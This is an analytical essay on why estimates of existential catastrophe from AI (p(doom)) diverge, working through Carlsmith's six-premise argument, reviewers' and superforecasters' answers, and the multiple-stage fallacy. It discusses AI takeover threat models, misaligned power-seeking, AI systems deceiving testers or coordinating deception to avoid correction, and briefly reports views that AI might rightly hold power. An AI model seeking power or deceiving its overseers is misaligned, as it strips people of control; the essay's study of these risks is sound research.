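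This is a big adjustment. Suppose Hinton reached 15% by taking a weighted average of his own 50% and the views of the people he had in mind, who average 5%. He must then have given his own view less than a quarter of the weight. There is a respectable argument for this. When well-informed people disagree this much, most of them must be badly wrong, and each has some reason to doubt their own estimate.

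When people adjust their estimates towards each other's, their disagreements look smaller than they are. If one person's reasoning gives 10% and another's gives 60%, and each moves halfway towards the other, both will report 35%. A listener would think they agreed, although neither had persuaded the other of anything. Averaging adjusted estimates is also risky, because it counts popular opinions once for the people who hold them and again for everyone who deferred to them.

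Kokotajlo, by contrast, doesn't seem to have adjusted much. When he gave his 70%, he said people below about 20% were being "very unreasonable", so he presumably gave their opinions little weight. His figure is 3.7 log-odds units above the middle of Hinton's 10–20% but at most 1.2 units above Hinton's own view. We can't tell from their remarks whether the two had the same event in mind, but if they did, at least two thirds of the apparent gap comes from comparing Kokotajlo's own view with Hinton's adjusted one.

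Hinton's adjusted figure is also ambiguous. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gives 10–20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades. TechSpot quotes him giving the same range for AI systems taking over, with no deadline. If both figures were precise, Hinton would have to believe that practically every takeover would lead to extinction within those three decades. More likely, he has one rough number for the whole subject, which would fit his description of all such figures as wild guesses.

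### How rough the numbers are

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which, taken literally, means they are precise only to within a factor of about three. He also said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, sometimes because he has considered new evidence but normally because his belief is imprecise.

Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four, a change of two units in log-odds, which is also the gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo. If other people's estimates fluctuate as much as Christiano's, two people could differ by that much just because they answered on different days. Few have reported how much their estimates fluctuate, so this is only a rough comparison.

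*Varieties of Doom* rejects the convention that anyone with a p(doom) over 10% is a "doomer". The essay also mentions an estimate of 12%, given with the warning that "doom" combines several concepts. A swing as large as Christiano's, which halves or doubles the odds, would move that estimate to about 6% or 21%, so the same person could fall on either side of the 10% threshold on different days.

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, tried to include his uncertainty in his numbers. In a comment on Christiano's post, he guessed there was a 60% chance that people would solve alignment before AI systems took over the world, and a 40% chance that the takeover would come first. He gave misuse of AI a 10% chance of being existentially bad. He also set aside 33% for *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which describes situations where people have no sound basis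 for calculating odds. Ngo used it for the chance that what happens won't fit any of his categories.

Multiplying these guesses gave him 24% for takeover (0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4), 31% for doom of either kind, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for "P(???)". His p(doom) is therefore 31% only if everything in the unknown third turns out well. It rises to 46% if that third divides between good and bad as the rest does, and to 64% if all of it turns out badly. Most people who publish a single number don't say how they treated outcomes they couldn't foresee.

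Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, and took this mainly as a sign that explicit probabilities are not very informative in this field. The two had reached similar totals from different beliefs, since Ngo was more sceptical that a catastrophe would happen without a takeover. Christiano replied that his numbers added little to his basic stance: takeover is a real possibility rather than an exotic one, the world will be moving very fast by the time powerful AI exists, and the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover. Ngo agreed with all of this.

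In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of earlier fires, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a theory of that quality, so they fall back on judgment, and nobody can check whether their judgment on such questions is any good. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has a related worry that in long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts, each step may look sound even though the concepts only loosely describe the world.

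Christiano replies to this kind of objection that he uses numbers to "quantify and communicate what I believe", and he doesn't claim to have a calibrated model that produces them. That is a good defence of stating a number but a weak one of using it in a cost-benefit calculation, where the difference between 5% and 20% might decide the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to that second use is strong. It matters less for understanding why proponents disagree, because the aim there is to explain their beliefs, reliable or not. Even a very rough number can show that one person expects catastrophe and another doesn't.

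### People who answered the same question

Four of the published estimates answer similar enough questions to be compared directly. All four concern a takeover by AI systems with bad or misaligned goals, none assumes a particular level of effort, and all date from 2022 or 2023.

| Person | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Katja Grace, 2023 | Bad AI agents control the future | 19% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
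| Buck Shlegeris, 2023 | AI coup | 25% |
| Eli Lifland, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover this century | 35% |

In *Will AI end everything?*, Grace considers only this scenario and says an overall guess should take others into account, so her 19% belongs with the takeover estimates. Lifland alone sets a deadline, and removing it could only raise his figure. The lowest and highest estimates are 1.2 log-odds units apart, less than Christiano's swing from one day to another, and Ngo's 24% would fit in the middle. These people may reason quite differently even though their estimates are close.

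Matching the question narrows the gap between Carlsmith and Soares much less. In 2021 they gave 5% and 77% for the same event, with the same deadline and no conditions. Soares's odds were about 64 times as high, a difference of six log-odds units, which Carlsmith's later increase to over 10% would reduce to just under five. One may have deferred to other people more than the other did, and both numbers are presumably as rough as everyone else's. But after subtracting two units for fluctuations as large as Christiano's, their 2021 odds still differ by a factor of 16.

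## Which premises separate a low estimate from a high one?

Carlsmith and Soares both built their 2021 estimates from smaller ones, so a reader can see where they disagree. Carlsmith broke the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. Open Philanthropy, his employer, then asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve of them, including Soares, agreed to have their reviews published. Kokotajlo put the overall probability of catastrophe at 65% and Aschenbrenner put it at 0.5%, and their answers on each premise show where they differ.

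### Carlsmith's six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. **Timelines (65%).** Developers will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems will also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they will model accurately enough what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).
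2. **Incentives (80%).** There will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith's main doubt is that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without any strategic planning.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
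4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about this premise very much.

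Multiplying the premises' probabilities in order lowers the total from 65% to 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. His 40% estimate for Disempowerment is conditional on the earlier premises, and his unconditional estimate is 5.4%.

Alignment difficulty is the hardest premise to interpret because it compares the difficulty of building aligned systems with the difficulty of building misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy. It could be false because alignment turns out to be easy, or because misaligned systems are so obviously bad that nobody wants to deploy them. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but he is much less sure about the situations a system will actually meet. He expects ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system deceives its testers, and he expects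 regulation and liability to make doubtful systems less attractive. But developers may deploy a system they doubt because it is very profitable or because a competitor would otherwise get ahead. A reviewer could share Carlsmith's view of the engineering and still give this premise 75% because they trust developers less.

Carlsmith's estimates are unstable too. His overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried optimistic and pessimistic numbers for the premises, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. He also regards the product of the six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point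 or two for such cases.

In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Shah reported trying the same exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, then decided his estimate for High-impact failures was too low and raised his overall estimate to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith mainly to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, and called the difference tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

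### The reviewers' answers

Seven of the other reviewers make a useful comparison. Besides Kokotajlo and Lifland, mentioned earlier, they are Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney; Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became known for predicting very rapid AI progress. Their answers date from 2021 to 2023. Open Philanthropy added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, so nearly all the answers predate the models that brought p(doom) to public attention.

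| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
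| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| *Highest ÷ lowest* | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 108 |

The products are close to the totals the reviewers stated themselves, except for Kokotajlo, who stated 65% and worried that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel are near the border between proponents and sceptics. Their totals are under 1%, but rise to about 2.1% and 1.4% assuming APS systems arrive by 2070.

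Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment have the widest ranges. Garfinkel gives 15% for Alignment difficulty because he thinks developers may find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. He also doubts instrumental convergence as Carlsmith states it. Kokotajlo and Lifland both give 75%.

Aschenbrenner puts Disempowerment at 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at 95%. Aschenbrenner expects people to correct misaligned systems fairly easily, unless the systems improve extremely fast or many of them keep up a coordinated deception for a long time. He points to the number of competing actors, cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems. Kokotajlo thinks the world could miss out on useful warning shots in many ways, and he doubts that people would respond adequately even if there were some.

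The reviewers disagree about Catastrophe partly for ethical reasons. Aschenbrenner thinks the values of uncorrected AI systems would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human values. Tarsney suggests that in some of the futures where AI systems take power, humans ought to have given it to them.

People with different beliefs can also reach similar totals. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous software engineer both put the total at 2%. Wallace gives only 10% for Timelines, but 95% for High-impact failures and 75% for Disempowerment. The engineer gives 90% for Timelines and 10% for High-impact failures, expecting people to learn from early warnings. If APS systems arrived next year and nothing else changed, Wallace's estimate would rise about tenfold and the engineer's would hardly move.

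### Each premise's share of the gap

Kokotajlo's product is 8.5 times Carlsmith's. If Kokotajlo's answers replace Carlsmith's one at a time, the number of percentage points each one adds depends on the order. Changing Disempowerment first, from 40% to 95%, raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 12.2%, a gain of 7 points. Changing it last raises the total from 18.3% to 43.5%, a gain of 25 points.

In both cases, though, the change multiplies the total by 2.375 (95 ÷ 40). Ratios don't depend on the order, and logarithms turn their product into a sum. If Kokotajlo's answers are k₁ to k₆, Carlsmith's are c₁ to c₆, and K and C are the two products, then

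log(K/C) = log(k₁/c₁) + log(k₂/c₂) + … + log(k₆/c₆).

Each premise's share of the gap is its term on the right divided by the total. For Disempowerment, this is log 2.375 ÷ log 8.48, or 40%. The calculation uses log probabilities rather than log-odds because only the conditional probabilities, not their odds, multiply to give the overall estimate.

The next table applies this method to two pairs of people, and its last column covers all eight people. In that column, each premise's share is the covariance between its logarithm and the logarithm of the product, divided by the variance of the product's logarithm. A premise gets a large share if people's answers on it differ widely and those who give it a high probability also tend to have a high overall estimate. The shares are calculated from the reviewers' published answers; the reviewers did not report them. Some columns don't add up to 100%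 because of rounding.

| Premise | Kokotajlo against Carlsmith | Kokotajlo against Aschenbrenner | All eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Incentives | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Alignment difficulty | 29% | 14% | 27% |
| High-impact failures | 15% | 7% | 11% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 35% | 28% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 15% | 11% |
| *Ratio of the products* | 8.5 | 84 | – |

Disempowerment has the largest share in each column. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith disagree most about what happens after misaligned AI systems have done enormous damage. Carlsmith thinks things would look dire by then, but he expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He notes that people have held back from technologies before, such as by building fewer nuclear power stations after accidents and not cloning humans. Kokotajlo thinks humanity almost certainly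 loses once things have gone that far.

Alignment difficulty is the second-largest contributor in that comparison, and together the two premises account for about 70% of the gap. The gap between Lifland and Carlsmith divides in nearly the same way, with 39% from Disempowerment and 36% from Alignment difficulty. The two men agree exactly on Timelines and Catastrophe.

Timelines has a small share partly because the deadline is as late as 2070. Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, yet his 77% by 2070 is only 12 points above Carlsmith's 65%. Their estimates would probably have differed much more if the deadline had been 2035.

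When Kokotajlo is compared with Aschenbrenner, Timelines' share of the gap rises to a quarter and Catastrophe's to 15%. Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures, so the product of his answers is a tenth of Carlsmith's only because of the other three premises. His answer for Timelines is also out of date. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), Aschenbrenner's 2024 writing and a 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues both give 2027 as the expected date for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo now agreed on Timelines and kept their other answers, their products would differ by a factor of 27 instead of 84.

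Garfinkel is an exception to the pattern. Alignment difficulty accounts for 34% of the gap between him and Kokotajlo, and Disempowerment for 25%. The Incentives premise explains almost none of the spread across all eight people. Nanda and Levinstein give it the lowest probabilities, 50% and 65%, but their totals are higher than Carlsmith's. The two people with the lowest totals give it 80%, the same as Carlsmith. Incentives matters much more between some pairs, such as Kokotajlo and Nanda, where it accounts for 37% of the gap, more than any other premise.

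When someone's estimate is higher than Carlsmith's, his probability for each premise limits how much that premise can contribute to the gap. Certainty about Catastrophe would multiply his total by only about 1.05, whereas certainty about Disempowerment would multiply it by 2.5. He gave his lowest probabilities to Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, so those two could contribute the most. The column for all eight people provides a check because it doesn't use his numbers as the starting point. The same two premises still rank highest there, with Timelines close behind.

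Sceptics can disagree about the same premises more strongly. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and 0.5% for Disempowerment. He wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubts that any disempowerment would be permanent. His overall estimate is about one in five million, and those two answers account for 82% of the gap between it and Kokotajlo's. His 75% for Timelines is higher than Carlsmith's.

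### Soares's three premises

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021) uses a shorter version of the argument, taken from the appendix to Carlsmith's report. This version keeps Timelines unchanged, combines Incentives with Alignment difficulty, and combines the last three premises into the single premise that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these three premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a little under 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

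| | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap | Same share for Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 9% | 8% |
| Alignment much harder than misalignment | 35% | 95% | 35% | 35% |
| Disempowerment amounting to catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% | 57% |

The last column gives Kokotajlo's shares from the six-premise version, added up in the same groups. The two columns are almost identical, even though Soares's product is 17 times Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's is 8.5 times Carlsmith's. Soares seems to disagree with Carlsmith in the same way Kokotajlo does, but more strongly, though this comparison is based on only three numbers.

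Soares's reasons help explain why the last group matters so much. Carlsmith leaves room for a long period in which AI systems do serious damage but people can still contain them, while Soares thinks that period is very short. He argues that a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage is probably close to one that can defeat everybody, so the world is unlikely to get a huge but survivable warning. If so, High-impact failures and Disempowerment are almost the same event, and a probability near 95% for the second given the first follows.

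Soares gives a 23% chance of avoiding this catastrophe, and most of that comes from his 15% chance that APS systems will not be possible by 2070. If they do become possible by then, his answers imply a less than 10% chance of avoiding it.

Some of the gap may come from the definition of APS systems. Soares says he used his own, broader idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about. His test is whether a system can reason long and deeply enough to reach technologies that could kill everyone. He also counts many more things as planning than he thinks Carlsmith does, including merely designing a machine that has to work in the real world. A broader class of systems is easier to build by 2070, which would raise his first answer, but the effect on his other two answers isn't obvious.

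### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also wanted numbers from people who don't specialise in AI risk. It paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, whom Open Philanthropy describes as people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a group, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared the final medians with his own answers.

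| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Stated overall probability* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| *Product of the rows above* | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

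The superforecasters' final medians were higher than Carlsmith's answers for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty. Those three medians multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their medians for the other three premises multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. The superforecasters therefore expected misaligned AI to be a more common problem than Carlsmith did, but thought people would nearly always prevent it from becoming a disaster. The biggest difference is again on Disempowerment, where their median was one eighth of his answer.

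The superforecasters may have had weaker systems in mind. They gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ but questions whether they differ enough to justify such a gap. If the superforecasters considered APS systems a fairly modest achievement, they would naturally doubt that such systems could disempower everybody.

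Their 40% for Catastrophe is also hard to compare with a forecast of events. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics, and says he is less inclined to defer to forecasters about it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so the groups would still disagree.

The product of the medians doesn't match the overall median of 1% because medians need not multiply. Suppose three people answer two questions:

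- Anna gives 10% and 90%, which multiply to 9%.
- Ben gives 90% and 10%, which also multiply to 9%.
- Chloe gives 10% and 10%, which multiply to 1%.

The median answer to each question is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, although two of the three people think the overall chance is 9%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median overall probability. In September 2022, the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times their median overall probability of 0.3%.

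Much as in the example, the superforecasters were pessimistic about different premises. One gave 2% for High-impact failures and 50% for Disempowerment, while another gave 60% and 1%. A few also gave totals far from the product of their own answers. One gave a total of 15%, but that person's answers multiply to 0.4%. The 1% therefore better summarizes what the group believed about the whole argument, and the separate medians better show where it differed from Carlsmith.

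Even the 1% depends on the wording. In a separate question, the group gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential by 2200 because people lose control of AGI. Multiplying by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%. That is more than double the 1% for Carlsmith's argument, though the separate question allows an extra 130 years and doesn't require all six premises.

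### Few reviewers and one kind of catastrophe

Eight people are a very small sample, and replacing one of them can change the shares considerably. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask about its own analyst's report and paid for the superforecasters' review. There is no sign that it hid unwelcome answers, since it published Thorstad's. However, one reviewer, an economist, declined to make their review public. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Even so, only Soares and Kokotajlo had totals above 50%, so it is hard to say whether other people with high estimates disagree with Carlsmith at the same points.

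The shares also depend on how Carlsmith divided the argument into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers similar ground but treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, while Carlsmith includes both in Alignment difficulty. Garfinkel gave that combined premise 15%. If asked about the two claims separately, he might have given a fairly high probability that AI systems will have the wrong goals and a low one that they will seek power because of them.

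Finally, Carlsmith's six premises cover only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI seeking power. They leave out cases where people use obedient AI to do terrible things, or where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Growiec and Prettner also describe a takeover in which people hand over decisions willingly, because firms that keep slower humans in charge lose to firms that don't. Levinstein asked Carlsmith to pay more attention to this possibility. Someone who expects it could give low answers for several of the premises and still have a high p(doom). Lifland's total for Carlsmith's argument was 30%, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35–40%.

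## Does breaking the argument into steps change the answer?

The probabilities Kokotajlo gave for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 43.5%, yet he put the probability of catastrophe at 65%. He attributes the difference to what Yudkowsky named the *multiple-stage fallacy* about a decade ago, the alleged error of reaching a low probability by splitting an event into many steps and giving each step too low a probability. If the error is common, some of the gap between low and high estimates comes from how people calculate rather than what they believe about AI.

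### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, whom Max Harms of MIRI quotes, lists three mistakes people make when they estimate a probability by breaking an argument into steps. They don't adjust the probability of each step enough for the assumption that the earlier steps happened. They treat every step as necessary when there are other ways to reach the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make any outcome look unlikely.

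Soares's example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got about 2%. But a candidate who has survived three stages is probably strong, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%. This reasoning would have been weak even if Trump had lost, and his victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

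Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% has the same flaw. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain will assign something like 50% to each step, and multiplying these gives 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's figure lies between the two, so Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

The evidence is mixed on whether breaking the argument into steps changes the answer. Carlsmith's probabilities for individual premises range from 40% to 95%, and his three-premise version gives almost the same total as his six-premise one. If adding steps lowered his answer, the shorter version should have given a much higher total. However, he says in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he included the shorter version partly to address this worry, so he already had it in mind when he chose the numbers. Soares tried both versions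 himself. He got 77% with three premises, predicted that six would give a lower number, and then got 69%.

Kokotajlo objects more specifically that much of the optimism about the premises depends on, or goes along with, getting useful warning shots. If they never come, several premises become more likely at once. He also argues for giving at least minimal weight to the views of pessimists, which can raise an overall estimate without changing any one premise. The effect is large. Given his 77% for Timelines, his answers on the individual premises imply a 57% chance of catastrophe once developers can build APS systems, while his stated total implies 84%.

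### Lists for catastrophe and lists for survival

Suppose catastrophe requires six things, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. If survival instead requires six things with the same chances, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of catastrophe is 74%. So a person who habitually answers "probably, about 80%" will sound optimistic or pessimistic depending on which list she was given.

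Carlsmith tried to guard against framing effects by also wording his premises positively, as claims that things will go well. Soares replies that this changes only the wording. Humanity still survives if any one of the good things happens, so a 5% chance of catastrophe simply becomes a 95% chance of survival. He thinks Carlsmith should also consider a list of things that must *all* go right. To show how such a list feels, he imagines someone giving three requirements for survival 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. (He says these aren't his own numbers.)

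Carlsmith objects that survival surely doesn't require all three things on Soares's list. Humanity might survive even if AGI comes within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the alignment problem. If people still have a 50% chance of surviving when something on the list goes wrong, the probability of catastrophe falls from 77.5% to about 39%.

The same objection applies to lists of requirements for catastrophe. If someone gives Carlsmith's list a 5% chance of being fully met and Soares's list a 22.5% chance, the two add up to only 27.5%. In the other 72.5% of cases, neither list is fully met, but humanity still either survives or doesn't. Carlsmith counts nearly all of these cases as survival, while Soares leans towards counting them as catastrophe. They may disagree about theory rather than arithmetic.

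Lifland has a related objection. He would like people to estimate the chance of reaching a state in which a catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, not only the chance of avoiding one. He compares this to how players of strategy board games think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. One possible intermediate state is that the major developers agree to slow down, use safer AI systems to watch for dangerous ones, and do a great deal of alignment research.

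Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will disempower humanity. But humanity stays safe only if no developer deploys a system that does this. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten avoid it is only 35%. Very high probabilities of catastrophe may therefore be justified, even though they feel overconfident to the person giving them.

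Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state is important and that his report could have emphasised it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a near-ideal future would bring in too many other issues, including human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes has to know which states are stable enough to prevent them. He seems right, but their framings differ partly because a stable state has to last, whereas Carlsmith's question only covers the period up to 2070.

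Long lists can also exaggerate danger. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, where someone names many separate ways for an event to happen and slightly overestimates each. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 2% chance each give a combined chance of 18%. If a cautious person rounds each up to 5%, the combined chance becomes 40%. Harms gets a similar result by dividing the next century into years. Anyone who thinks 99% sounds about right for humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence each year is committed to a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

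### When premises share a cause

Invented numbers can illustrate Yudkowsky's point about updating. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal odds. An argument for catastrophe has three premises, each with a 90% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each premise has a 60% chance of being true, and multiplying the three probabilities together gives 21.6%.

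The true probability is higher. If alignment is hard, all three premises hold with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. If it is easy, the probability is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The average of the two is 37.8%.

The first calculation went wrong because each premise that turns out true is evidence that alignment is hard. It triples the odds, since it is three times as likely in the hard case. Someone who takes this into account will give a higher answer each time:

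| | Chance that alignment is hard, given the earlier premises | Chance that this premise is true |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Premise 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Premise 3 | 90% | 84% |

These answers multiply to 37.8%, so dividing the argument into steps did not distort the result. The error gets much worse with more premises. Six premises of this kind would seem to give 4.7%, close to Carlsmith's total, when the correct answer is 27%.

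Carlsmith replies that he asks for conditional probabilities, as in the last column of the table. For any events A, B and C, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). So if people answer the questions as asked, breaking the argument into steps can't distort the probability that all the premises are true.

Carlsmith also thinks that some claims need several unrelated things to happen. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Refusing to split up such a claim would hide how unlikely it is. When premises share a cause, he would make that cause a separate premise. In Silver's case, that premise might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

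For AI, Carlsmith suggests a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. He doubts that how hard alignment is has much to do with when AI arrives. But Soares partly persuaded him that if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it is more likely to also take control than he had thought, and he considered revising his estimate for Disempowerment.

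It is hard to check whether people answer as asked. The survey for the superforecasters described the fallacy and asked whether their premises multiplied to something significantly different from their direct estimate, and in which direction. The group's medians can't settle this, because the product of the median probabilities for each premise need not equal the median total. The forecaster who gave a total of 15% when their premises multiplied to 0.4% is a clearer case, although part of that gap may come from catastrophes outside the six premises.

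### Two essays with totals near 3%

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He lists five things that could prevent one and multiplies the chances that each fails.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
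| Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and says that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Harms doubts that he adjusted the figures enough for those failures, and the two 70% figures are a good place to check. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, alignment is probably hard, which should make other methods less likely to succeed too.

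Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that any given approach works 95% of the time in the easy case and 45% in the hard one. The average is 70%, as in the essay. But if ordinary training fails, there is a 92% chance that alignment is hard, so the next approach has only a 49% chance of working. Replacing the second 70% with 49% raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. Bentham's Bulldog could keep his 70% by arguing that deliberate methods, such as reading an AI system's internal workings, are much more powerful than ordinary training, but he would then have to believe that they usually work even when alignment is hard.

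Harms also points to catastrophes that aren't on the list, such as a gradual loss of human control or a single rogue system with a weapon nobody can defend against. Bentham's Bulldog himself puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in *other* ways at about 8%. Adding that to his 2.6% gives almost 11%, so his lower figure depends heavily on which catastrophes he counts.

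The other essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, just after its author had debated Shapira in public. He worked through Shapira's list of eleven claims, each of which, if true, would be a reason not to expect doom. The list alone gave him a probability of about 31%. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters aren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments don't seem to be either, which brought his estimate for doom by 2040 down to 2.76%.

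He calls these Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds by the same three numbers gives a probability of 3.8%. The three factors also count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Superforecasters may be calm partly because past predictions of doom failed, and the study he relied on had deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. If all three factors reflect the same consideration, keeping only the strongest, 0.2, would make his estimate about 8%.

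The list may also include some double counting. He gives a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness and a 40% chance that AGI will be aligned by default. If these are separate routes to safety, there is a 42% chance that both fail. If moral goodness is one way for AGI to be aligned by default, the chance is 60%. He is more careful about deliberate alignment work, estimating a 20% chance that it succeeds if AGI is not aligned by default.

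Before he began, he believed the answer was between 1% and 5%, and he admits that readers should be suspicious because his result fell in the middle of that range. One commenter guessed that he might have chosen different adjustments if the list had produced a different number. Splitting an argument into steps does little to prevent this, because each step requires choosing another number.

### Could the format produce both 5% and 95%?

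In principle, it could. Someone who answers 61% to each of six questions gets a 5% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all six things to happen, and a 95% chance if survival requires all six. In the real cases where one person tried two formats, the answers shifted less. The table gives these shifts in base-2 log-odds.

| Person and formats | Estimates | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, six premises and three | 69% and 77% | 0.6 units |
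| Kokotajlo, product and direct estimate | 43.5% and 65% | 1.3 units |
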